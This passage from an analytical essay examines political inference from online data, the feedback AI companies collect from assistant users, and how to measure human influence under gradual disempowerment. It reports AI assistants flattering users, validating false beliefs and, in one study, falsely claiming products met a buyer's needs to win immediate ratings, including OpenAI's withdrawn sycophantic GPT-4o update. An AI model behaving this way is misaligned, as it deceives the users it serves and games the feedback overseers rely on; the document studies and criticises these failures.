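The models described so far had to learn from labelled examples which habits go with which politics, and one or two thousand volunteers provide few of them. Language models have already learned many such associations from their training text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party, and on 1,992 Reddit users whom they classified by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

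They gave each text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked which party was more likely, with a confidence score from 1 to 5. They then took a majority vote among each user's highest-confidence results. The scores below are macro F1, which is close to the share of correct guesses here because the two groups were about the same size.

| Texts by the same set of users | Debate.org | Reddit |
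|---|---|---|
| Outside politics | 0.685 (about 0.10 bits) | 0.799 (about 0.28 bits) |
| About politics | 0.750 (about 0.19 bits) | 0.829 (about 0.34 bits) |

On Debate.org, texts about religion revealed users' political leanings nearly as well as texts about politics did, with a score of 0.742. Texts about sports, music and fashion were less revealing. Texts outside the politics category can still touch on politics, as when someone mentions abortion in a debate about health. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without texts that a classifier judged to be political, and the model still did well. But all these users had stated a party or posted in a partisan forum, so they were easier to classify than most people.

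The study also shows that results depend on the method as well as the data. On single texts, the best conventional models scored 0.612 for Debate.org and 0.579 for Reddit, while GPT-4o scored 0.647 and 0.624. In bits, GPT-4o extracted about twice as much from the same words. There is a general rule behind this. If $Y$ is the record and $f(Y)$ is whatever a model makes of it, then

$$I(X;f(Y))\le I(X;Y)$$

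Processing a record can lose information about $X$ but cannot add any. The 0.016 bits from German browsing is therefore an estimate of what one model extracted from category totals, and the full log may contain much more. Bach and colleagues point out that full web addresses can include news article titles and search terms, which neither German study used. The only firm upper limit on what the log could reveal about interest in politics is the entropy of the answer, which is at most 2 bits.

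Still, a more capable model does not always extract more information. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used language models to guess personal details of 891 Australians from 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them. At best, the models identified party preference correctly 41.6 per cent of the time, choosing from five options. The researchers describe this as dramatically better than their baselines, one of which was right only 3 per cent of the time because it reflected national voting rather than the unusual group who volunteered. Labor supporters made up 37 per cent of participants, so always guessing Labor would have done nearly as well as the best model. At this accuracy, Fano's inequality does not guarantee that the advertisements contain any information about party preference.

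On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, the newer GPT-5 identified the correct party 25 times and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash 32 times. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that a better model would find more political information. The advertisements also record what users were shown, so any political information in them comes from how Facebook and its advertisers chose an audience, and only indirectly from what the users did.

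### Deliberate acts and routine visits

Routine website visits are often ambiguous signs of political views. Kirkizh and colleagues note that people who book flights and hotels may be cosmopolitan or nationalist, depending on where they go. Someone who visits a gambling site may have money to spare or be short of it. A like on a politician's post is a much clearer sign, because it concerns politics, identifies a party and usually signals approval.

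A like is also public. People who press the button accept that others may associate them with the politician, and many would do this only for someone they support. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, use the term "behavioural residue" for traces that people leave unconsciously, such as browsing histories. Kirkizh and colleagues found little in browsing data that their models could use to predict attitudes, although they had chosen it partly because people may hide their real tastes on social media.

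The gap between 0.016 bits and 0.5 bits exaggerates how much more a like reveals about someone's politics than a visit does. The two studies asked about different things, and the Danish one included only people who had reacted to politicians at least once. The Twitter results suggest such people are much easier to classify whatever the method. A fairer test would compare the browsing and political likes of the same people, using the same question about how they vote.

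### Predicting a view and expressing one

Suppose a party has the support of 30 per cent of people over 60 and 10 per cent of everyone else, and half the population is over 60. A woman's browsing, full of pension advice and garden centres, reveals beyond doubt that she is over 60. Averaged over the population, knowing someone's age group gives

$$h(0.2)-\tfrac12\big[h(0.3)+h(0.1)\big]\approx0.05\ \text{bits}$$

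about whether they support the party. That is three times what Bach and colleagues' model extracted about votes for the AfD. But the woman did not express support for the party by reading about pensions.

In the German data too, much of what browsing revealed about politics probably reflected people's circumstances, such as their age, income and occupation. Browsing and app use predicted age and sex far better than they predicted votes, and a model that used only people's circumstances predicted votes about as well as one that used the tracking data. When Bach and colleagues combined the two, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for the AfD and from 0.68 to 0.70 for the Greens.

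A person can choose whether to express a political view and how to qualify it. A prediction of her view relies on what other people with similar records have said or done. Suppose a model predicts that a woman supports a party because of the gardening pages she reads. If she turned against the party but kept reading the same pages, the prediction would not change, and she could not correct it unless she knew about it. Of the people whom Bach and colleagues' model labelled AfD voters, 74 per cent had voted for another party. The researchers warn that companies already attach political labels to users, and that others may treat these labels as true.

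Inferring people's political views, however accurately, is different from those people expressing them. Kitchener and colleagues worry that people with democratic sympathies in authoritarian countries could reveal their views through apparently harmless online activity. A government that identified these people this way would know more about what they wanted, and might use that knowledge to silence them.

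A political like expresses approval and can also be used to predict a vote. A Dane who likes a politician's post about hospitals publicly approves of that post, but we can only infer that she will vote for the politician's party. Kristensen and colleagues' model, when given only each person's latest like, was wrong 56 per cent of the time. Mutual information does not distinguish endorsements from inferences, so an analyst should report what people deliberately endorsed separately from what a model inferred about them.

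## Reading feedback from users of AI assistants

People tell AI assistants what they want in words. A user might write "I can't sleep, what should I do?", whereas on a video feed her sleeplessness would have to be inferred from her watching videos at midnight. Assistants also collect ratings and usage data, as other apps do, and their makers use this feedback to train new versions and decide which ones to release.

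### What assistants record and where it goes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages at which the company uses feedback from ChatGPT users. During training, OpenAI gives the model prompts, scores its replies with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety, and whether users like the replies. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

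| Record | What it may show | What else could explain it | How a company can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | What the user asked for and corrected | She was testing the assistant or playing a role | Training examples |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether she approved of the reply | It flattered her, or told her something unwelcome | Reward signal, comparison of versions |
| Request for another answer | Dissatisfaction with the first | She wanted several options | Pairs of a rejected and a preferred answer |
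| Copying the answer | She found it useful | She wanted to check it or show someone a mistake | Sign of a successful reply |
| Return visit | The assistant helped last time | Habit, or a job that requires it | Comparison of versions |

OpenAI describes using thumbs ratings in training, and both ratings and usage patterns in launch decisions. The table's uses for copying and repeated requests are possible ones, inferred from the kind of data.

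Even a considered vote between two answers depends partly on how quickly each one appears. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, and showing a stored one almost instantly. On average across 265 texts shown both ways, the same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

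If half the answers appeared each way, the manner of delivery would provide about 0.06 bits of information about whether a text won its vote. That is twice the information a click provided about endorsement in the earlier example with 60 matches in 100. An analyst should therefore treat delivery as part of exposure, like an article's position in a list.

Speed also affects whether people keep talking. In 324,029 conversations on the site, each doubling of the wait during the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues detected no effect on the votes. A fall in follow-up questions may therefore mean the servers are busy, and comparing two equally slow answers would not reveal the problem.

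### What people say in their own words

The request "Write to my sister about the wedding, but don't apologise" carries about 57 bits at one bit per character, while a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down carries at most one. The request also includes a purpose and a limit, which a click would not reveal. If the user then objects that the draft sounds cold, the company learns what was wrong with it, which it could not learn from a thumbs down.

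But most of those 57 bits identify the task. If the benchmark is whether she would endorse sending the message after a day's thought, the answer holds at most one bit, and the assistant may learn little of it from her request. Her reason for not wanting to apologise may be that she did nothing wrong or that she is still angry. The assistant knows only her side of the quarrel, and it rarely learns whether she sent the message or how her sister took it.

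Her words also depend partly on the assistant's. If it calls her sister manipulative, she may use the word herself in her next message, and an analyst who reads only her side would take it for her own opinion. Some requests ask the assistant to supply the preference. Someone who writes "tell me what to do" is asking for guidance but has said almost nothing about what they want to happen.

### Conversations with "disempowerment potential"

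Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which this kind of influence could go wrong. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. It takes these forms:

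- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms a false or unfounded belief, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, as when she sends a break-up message that the assistant wrote.

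By this definition, relying on an assistant is not harmful in itself. Someone who asks for a complete draft of a difficult letter may get one that says exactly what she means.

The main sample contained 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. Software grouped and summarised similar cases so that researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

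Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a service would have about 76,000 severe cases a day among 100 million conversations. The other two severe forms each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

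These rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human except when the human chose "severe". In tests, the filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

### Thumbs up, and later regret

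Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, all rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This held for all three forms and across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. In the December sample, 0.018 per cent of conversations (about 270) showed signs of distorted actions and 0.048 per cent (about 720) showed signs of distorted beliefs. Some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

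Ratings differed in the same way. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements had far fewer thumbs-ups than average, while those with signs of distorted beliefs had more. The first result follows partly from the method, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by the regret that users expressed. It still suggests that thumbs ratings can reflect a harm if the user notices it and returns to the same conversation to complain. If the user discovers the harm a week later, or never, any thumbs-up she gave stays in the data.

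These comparisons do not prove that users prefer to be misled. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked other parts of it. The researchers also did not know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. They suggest that the ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else's judgement.

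Training on human preferences may not fully reproduce the pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such models predict which replies people would prefer and supply a reward signal in training. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so the model was less biased towards them than the raw thumbs data suggested, but it did not correct the problem either.

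### Experiments with flattering answers

Randomly assigning people to different replies can show how similar people rate them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. The paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

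In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted to a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own past.

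| Effect of the flattering reply, in points | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
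| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. All the effects are statistically significant. Participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

The preference for flattery is easy to miss in individual ratings. The published margin of error implies that quality ratings in the third experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow bell curves and we pick one user of each model at random, the user of the flattering model would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. A company that compares ratings from thousands of users would easily find this difference, and might conclude that the flattering version was better.

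Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model, which makes the effects harder to interpret. In the third experiment, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. The second model's lower ratings may reflect dislike of unfair criticism as well as a liking for flattery, especially since nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The researchers also asked participants whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

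However, the flattering condition was realistic, because it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Across 11 models available in 2025, the AI approved 49 per cent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so they were unlikely to have rated it lower for flattery they had not noticed.

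### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, illustrates the risk of training on user ratings. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some to the use of memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

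OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Say that the main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total reward is

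$$R=(1-w)M+wT$$

where $M$ and $T$ are the two scores.

| Weight of thumbs data | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once the weight on the thumbs signal passes 0.25. A small increase in that weight can therefore reverse what the model learns to do, even though the main signal still counts for most of the total. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no separate results for the thumbs signal, so ratings may have contributed much or little.

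OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

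That trial was weaker support than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings, among other measures, to judge it. If users tend to reward agreement, that bias would both push the model towards flattery and make the flattering version look like an improvement.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let experts' concerns block a launch even when user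 trials looked good.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o and other older models when it introduced GPT-5. Platformer described the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI restored the older models within about a week. An organised complaint takes more effort than pressing a button, so it is better evidence that people mean what they say. But people who complain are self-selected, and their attachment to a model does not show whether it was good for them.

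### Asking again later, or asking an expert

Ratings are still useful. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and users know better than anyone whether a reply answered their question. Ratings are unreliable mostly on things users cannot yet judge, such as whether advice will work. Companies could therefore keep the immediate ratings and check them against later judgements or expert reviews.

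In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the value of later judgements with two shopping assistants. They trained one on ratings given straight after a conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a television had the resolution the customer required. A larger language model played the customers during training. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants, rate it, learn whether anything they bought met their requirements, and rate it again.

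| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers kept or returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two assistants almost the same immediate ratings, although the one trained on such ratings left them much worse off. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had the resolution the customer wanted, while the other assistant correctly said that none did. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate ratings, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases met their needs.

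The second rating came in the same session, so the difference came from learning the outcome rather than from having more time to think. Shopping suits this method unusually well because the researchers could give each participant a requirement that a television either met or didn't. Advice about a sister has no such test, and even a year later the user may not know how things would have gone if she had apologised.

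*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed ratings in everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with AI assistants. It asked again when they opened an email that seemed to concern the same subject, on average 44 hours later. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71.

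Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. The evidence is weak because the change in trust was only just statistically significant ($p=0.045$), the other four measures missed the usual threshold, and the study had only eight participants, who mostly asked about homework. The study's main contribution is to show that users can usefully be asked again once they have had some chance to check an assistant's answer.

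A developer could ask a random sample of users in this way and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as some video platforms do with surveys. Random sampling matters because asking for a second rating only when an email arrives, such as a hotel booking confirmation, could miss a conversation that led a user to cut off a friend.

Expert review can find problems that users don't notice, even later. The GPT-4o testers sensed that something was wrong before the launch, and their doubts would have been more useful if OpenAI had asked them specifically about flattery. Such questions could follow the format in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), where expert raters score each reply for trying too hard to please, separately from its clarity and tone, and rank replies while imagining that the person follows the advice for several months.

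Experts cannot replace users, however. A doctor can judge whether a reply describes a drug's side effects correctly, but not whether a patient should accept them in return for less pain. Expert review should probably override a thumbs-up on questions of fact. When the answer depends on the user's values, her own later judgement is the better check, and the expert should make sure that she had accurate information.

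### Which usage measures OpenAI follows

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, and worked with more than 90 physicians on guidelines for evaluating complex conversations. It said that after the GPT-4o update it had changed how it used feedback, and that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

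OpenAI does not count minutes, unlike the video platforms, which report viewing time as a success. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The experiments with flattery are another reason to doubt that measure, because flattering replies made people keener to ask again but less willing to repair their relationships.

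Using an AI assistant can create the preference that usage data is supposed to measure. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The participants chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. Heavier use can also be a sign that someone is doing badly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. The types of chatbot use that the researchers assigned had no significant effect, so unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more.

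Return visits can shape an assistant even if the company doesn't train on them. If the company tests many versions and releases those that bring people back, it will gradually select for whatever brings them back, whether that is better answers or more agreeable ones. OpenAI's other measure, whether users did what they came for, is closer to what people would endorse, but it depends on how the company decides what their goal was. If a user came for reassurance that she was right about her sister and got it, that would count as a success.

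## Turning data volume into an estimate of human influence

Companies use clicks, ratings and return visits to decide which version of a product to release. Some researchers want to know how much influence people have over their economy, culture and government, and whether that influence is shrinking.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence as AI improves, without any machine seizing power. In their account, people keep institutions on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to paying for labour. If AI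 did most of the work and paid most of the tax, governments and companies would depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

This is an argument from incentives and history, and nobody has yet measured the decline it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure it, such as tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular culture created by people, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

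In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) run into the same difficulty. They express the danger as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control it, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Bits appear to solve the problem because votes, purchases and clicks can all be measured in that one unit.

### Counting a vote in bits

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, analyses democracy as a communication technology. Its bandwidth is the amount of information each citizen can pass to the community and into decisions. A referendum question carries one bit, and a choice among four plausible candidates for mayor carries two. By the same count, as Tang says elsewhere, someone who votes for one of eight candidates uploads

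$$\log_2 8=3\ \text{bits}$$

every four years. A referendum on five proposals adds five more.

These figures are capacities, and real votes usually contain less information. If two of the eight candidates get 45 per cent each and the other six share the rest equally, the entropy of a vote is about 1.6 bits.

Tang argues that such a narrow channel cannot capture what people want, especially when a pandemic or a wave of deepfakes arrives between elections. The remedies Tang lists include petitions, referendums and participatory budgets (in which residents help decide how to spend public money), all of which people use to make themselves heard.

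Someone less careful might extend the count to everything people do. Suppose a woman watches 300 short videos a day, and the platform stores 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) about each viewing. Her log grows by

$$300\times8{,}000=2.4\ \text{million bits a day}$$

or 3.5 billion bits over the four years between elections. Added to the three bits of her vote, this makes her say in society appear to have grown more than a billionfold since she installed the app. The company could nearly double it again overnight by storing twice as much about her phone.

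The total would also rise sharply in some of the futures that worry Kulveit and colleagues, in which people have lost most of their economic power but have plenty of cheap entertainment in absorbing virtual worlds. Such people would produce enormous logs. The tally has four flaws, and correcting only the most obvious one would still leave activity on a feed counting for far more than voting.

### Most of the recorded bits are not about preferences

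In the earlier calculation, Facebook's old rules gave 0.014 bits of information per video about whether the video matched the viewer's interests, and a model trained on survey answers gave 0.12 bits. The table applies these figures to the woman's viewing and treats the videos as independent.

| Measure | Per video | Per day | Between elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged bits | 8,000 | 2.4 million | 3.5 billion |
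| Bits about her interests, survey-trained model | 0.12 | 37 | 53,000 |
| Bits about her interests, old rules | 0.014 | 4 | 6,300 |

The daily and four-year figures use the unrounded values per video. The platform gains one bit of information about her interests for every 65,000 bits it stores with the better model, compared with one for every 560,000 with the old rules.

Even 37 bits a day is probably too high, because her responses to different videos are not independent. Suppose her 300 videos cover ten topics and her interest in a video depends only on its topic. Ten yes-or-no answers would describe her interest in all 300, so the day's data could contain at most ten bits about her interests. Another 300 videos on the same topics the next day would add very little unless her tastes changed.

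Still, both 6,300 and 53,000 bits are far more than three. Someone who considered only these figures would conclude that her feed gives her thousands of times more influence than her vote.

### Preferences about videos are not preferences about laws

Suppose parliament is considering a cap on rents. The woman either supports it or does not, so her view $X$ holds at most one bit, and no record $Y$ of anything she does can carry more than that about it:

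$$I(X;Y)\le H(X)\le 1$$

However many bits the platform has about her taste in videos, her viewing would probably reveal only a small fraction of a bit about her opinion on the rent cap. Three months of browsing by German web users yielded about 0.016 bits on their interest in politics, which is easier to detect than an opinion on a particular law. A referendum on the cap could collect nearly the whole bit from her in a minute.

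An election reveals much less than a referendum about a voter's view on a single issue. Her choice among eight candidates conveys up to three bits, but it has to cover housing, defence, schools and whether she trusts the person, so those bits can't all be read as information about rent. Tang's complaint about the low bandwidth of voting is fair, but a log of what the voter watches doesn't solve the problem.

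Adding up bits also ignores how much each decision matters. A bit that decides which of two cat videos plays next counts as much as a bit that decides whether a country goes to war.

Viewing still has some influence. If millions of people watch cookery programmes, studios will make more of them, and Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people steer society. But they discuss the economy, culture and the state separately, and an estimate of influence should also keep them separate. The woman's viewing belongs under entertainment, and an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about her say over housing.

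### Knowing what people want can help someone steer them

Information about people can also reduce their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on the government. Suppose officials can tell from phone data which residents are about to organise a protest over the rent law, and detain them the night before. The data contains a lot of information about what these residents want, but they would have had more influence if the officials had known less.

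Governments have tried cruder versions. The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* describes how Washington supplied computers to South America's military dictatorships in the 1970s. In Uruguay, the authorities used computers to classify every citizen by "degree of dangerousness". A person's file might have recorded her political wishes quite accurately, and a tally of bits would count them as wishes she had expressed.

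The commercial version is milder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies have already made content more addictive by testing different versions on users, and they expect AI to find psychological weaknesses more efficiently. If a platform can tell that a woman is trying to give up gossip videos, it can show her fewer of them or time a notification for when she is most likely to give in, and the log looks the same in both cases.

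### Mutual information has no sign

As the earlier example showed, clicks that match a user's endorsements 40 times in 100 carry as much information as clicks that match them 60 times. The same applies to the link between what people want and what they get. Suppose a town council decides 100 questions, and a majority of residents favour "yes" on 50 and "no" on the other 50. If the council follows the majority on 80 questions, 40 from each group, each decision carries 0.28 bits of information about public opinion. Each decision would also carry 0.28 bits if the council did the opposite of what the majority wanted on those 80 questions and followed the majority on the other 20.

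Good opinion polls could predict either council's decisions equally well, even though the second council does the opposite of what its residents want. A feed can also use what it has learned about people and still act against their wishes. On X, Democrats' stated values correlated negatively with the posts the algorithm amplified, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

### From preference to outcome

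A preference has to pass through several steps to have any influence through data, and information can be lost at each one. Someone wants something, her behaviour partly reflects it, a company or government uses the record to make a decision, and the decision changes what happens.

Let $X$ be what she wants, $Y$ the record and $Z$ the decision. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(X;Z)\le I(Y;Z)$$

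This is the data processing inequality. The earlier rule that a model cannot add information to the log it reads is one case of it. The proof is short. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ together hold about $X$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Because $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$. The same argument with $X$ and $Z$ swapped shows that $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;Z)$ either. In a chain of any length, the mutual information between the first and last variables cannot exceed the mutual information across any single step.

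Usually less does. Suppose a user's clicks match what she endorses 80 times in 100, which is 0.28 bits, and the feed acts in line with her clicks 70 times in 100, which is 0.12 bits. If the errors are independent, the feed does what she endorses when both steps are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$$

That gives about 0.04 bits, a third of what the weaker step allows. Storing more data about each click would raise the figure only if it made the record match what she endorses more closely. Even a perfect record would raise it only to 0.12 bits, because the feed depends only weakly on the record.

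In an election, the tightest limit on information is the final result. An election with eight candidates has eight possible results, so the result can hold no more than three bits, even if 10 million people have each supplied three. Very little of that information is about any one voter. If a million people choose between two candidates as if by tossing coins, and one more person votes, the chance that she breaks a tie is about 1 in 1,250, and the result carries roughly half a millionth of a bit about her preference.

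By that measure, her vote gives her almost no influence, and a feed that shows her one extra cookery video gives her far more. Yet if 10,000 of those million voters switched from one candidate to the other, they would almost certainly decide the election. Ballots give people influence as a group, and calculating influence one person at a time leaves this out.

The inequality also depends on the order of events. It assumes that the record is the only route from her wishes to the decision. If she also writes to her member of parliament, the decision may reflect more of what she wants than her clicks revealed. The problem is more serious when the platform shapes what users want. Suppose a platform tosses a coin for each new user, shows her either football or cookery for a year, and by the end everyone prefers what they have been watching. What users want now matches what the platform shows them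 perfectly, and the mutual information is one bit. Yet the users had no influence, since the coin decided what each of them was shown.

### Responsiveness

Influence is better measured by asking what would happen if people wanted something else. Responsiveness is how far an outcome would change, and in which direction, if people's preferences changed and all else stayed the same. For a preference $X$ and an outcome $O$ that are each either 1 or 0, it is

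$$R=P(O=1\mid do(X=1))-P(O=1\mid do(X=0))$$

Here $do(X=1)$ means setting the preference to 1 and leaving everything else alone, rather than selecting people who already have that preference. The result is 1 if people always get what they want, −1 if they always get the opposite, and 0 if their wishes make no difference.

| How outcomes relate to preferences | Mutual information | Responsiveness |
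|---|---|---|
| People get what they want 80 times in 100 | 0.28 bits | 0.6 |
| People get the opposite 80 times in 100 | 0.28 bits | −0.6 |
| The outcome is fixed in advance | 0 bits | 0 |
| A coin decides, and people come to want the result | 1 bit | 0 |

The first two rows assume that preferences alone account for the pattern.

A system can satisfy people without responding to changes in what they want. A government that lives off oil might provide cheap petrol, and most of its citizens might be content. If they came to want buses and nothing changed, its responsiveness on transport would be zero, but nobody would have noticed while people still wanted petrol. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well a system satisfies what people want, and an estimate of disempowerment needs figures for both alignment and responsiveness.

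Influence also differs from activity. Someone who sends an AI agent to buy a camera may type one sentence and click on nothing, but her influence over the purchase is high if the agent would have bought a different camera had she wanted one. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the power to take the decisions back, replace the system or revise the arrangement. A fall in clicks therefore doesn't by itself show that influence has fallen.

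Responsiveness is close to a mirror image of performative power, which measures how far a platform can change what its users do. A platform can score highly on both. Like performative power, responsiveness has no single value, because it depends on which outcome the investigator picks and how large a change in preferences she considers.

More human influence is not always better. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. If feeds influence what voters want, a highly responsive government will turn that influence into law.

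### An experiment to estimate it

Researchers can randomly assign people an experience that changes their preferences, though they cannot assign the preferences themselves. Suppose they recruit 2,000 users of a short-video app. Half take a week of evening classes in astronomy, and the other half take an equally long course in book-keeping. Both courses take place away from the app, and neither teacher mentions it. A week later, the researchers ask everyone in a survey whether they would like to see astronomy videos. For the next month, they use a browser extension or a data export to record what the app shows each person.

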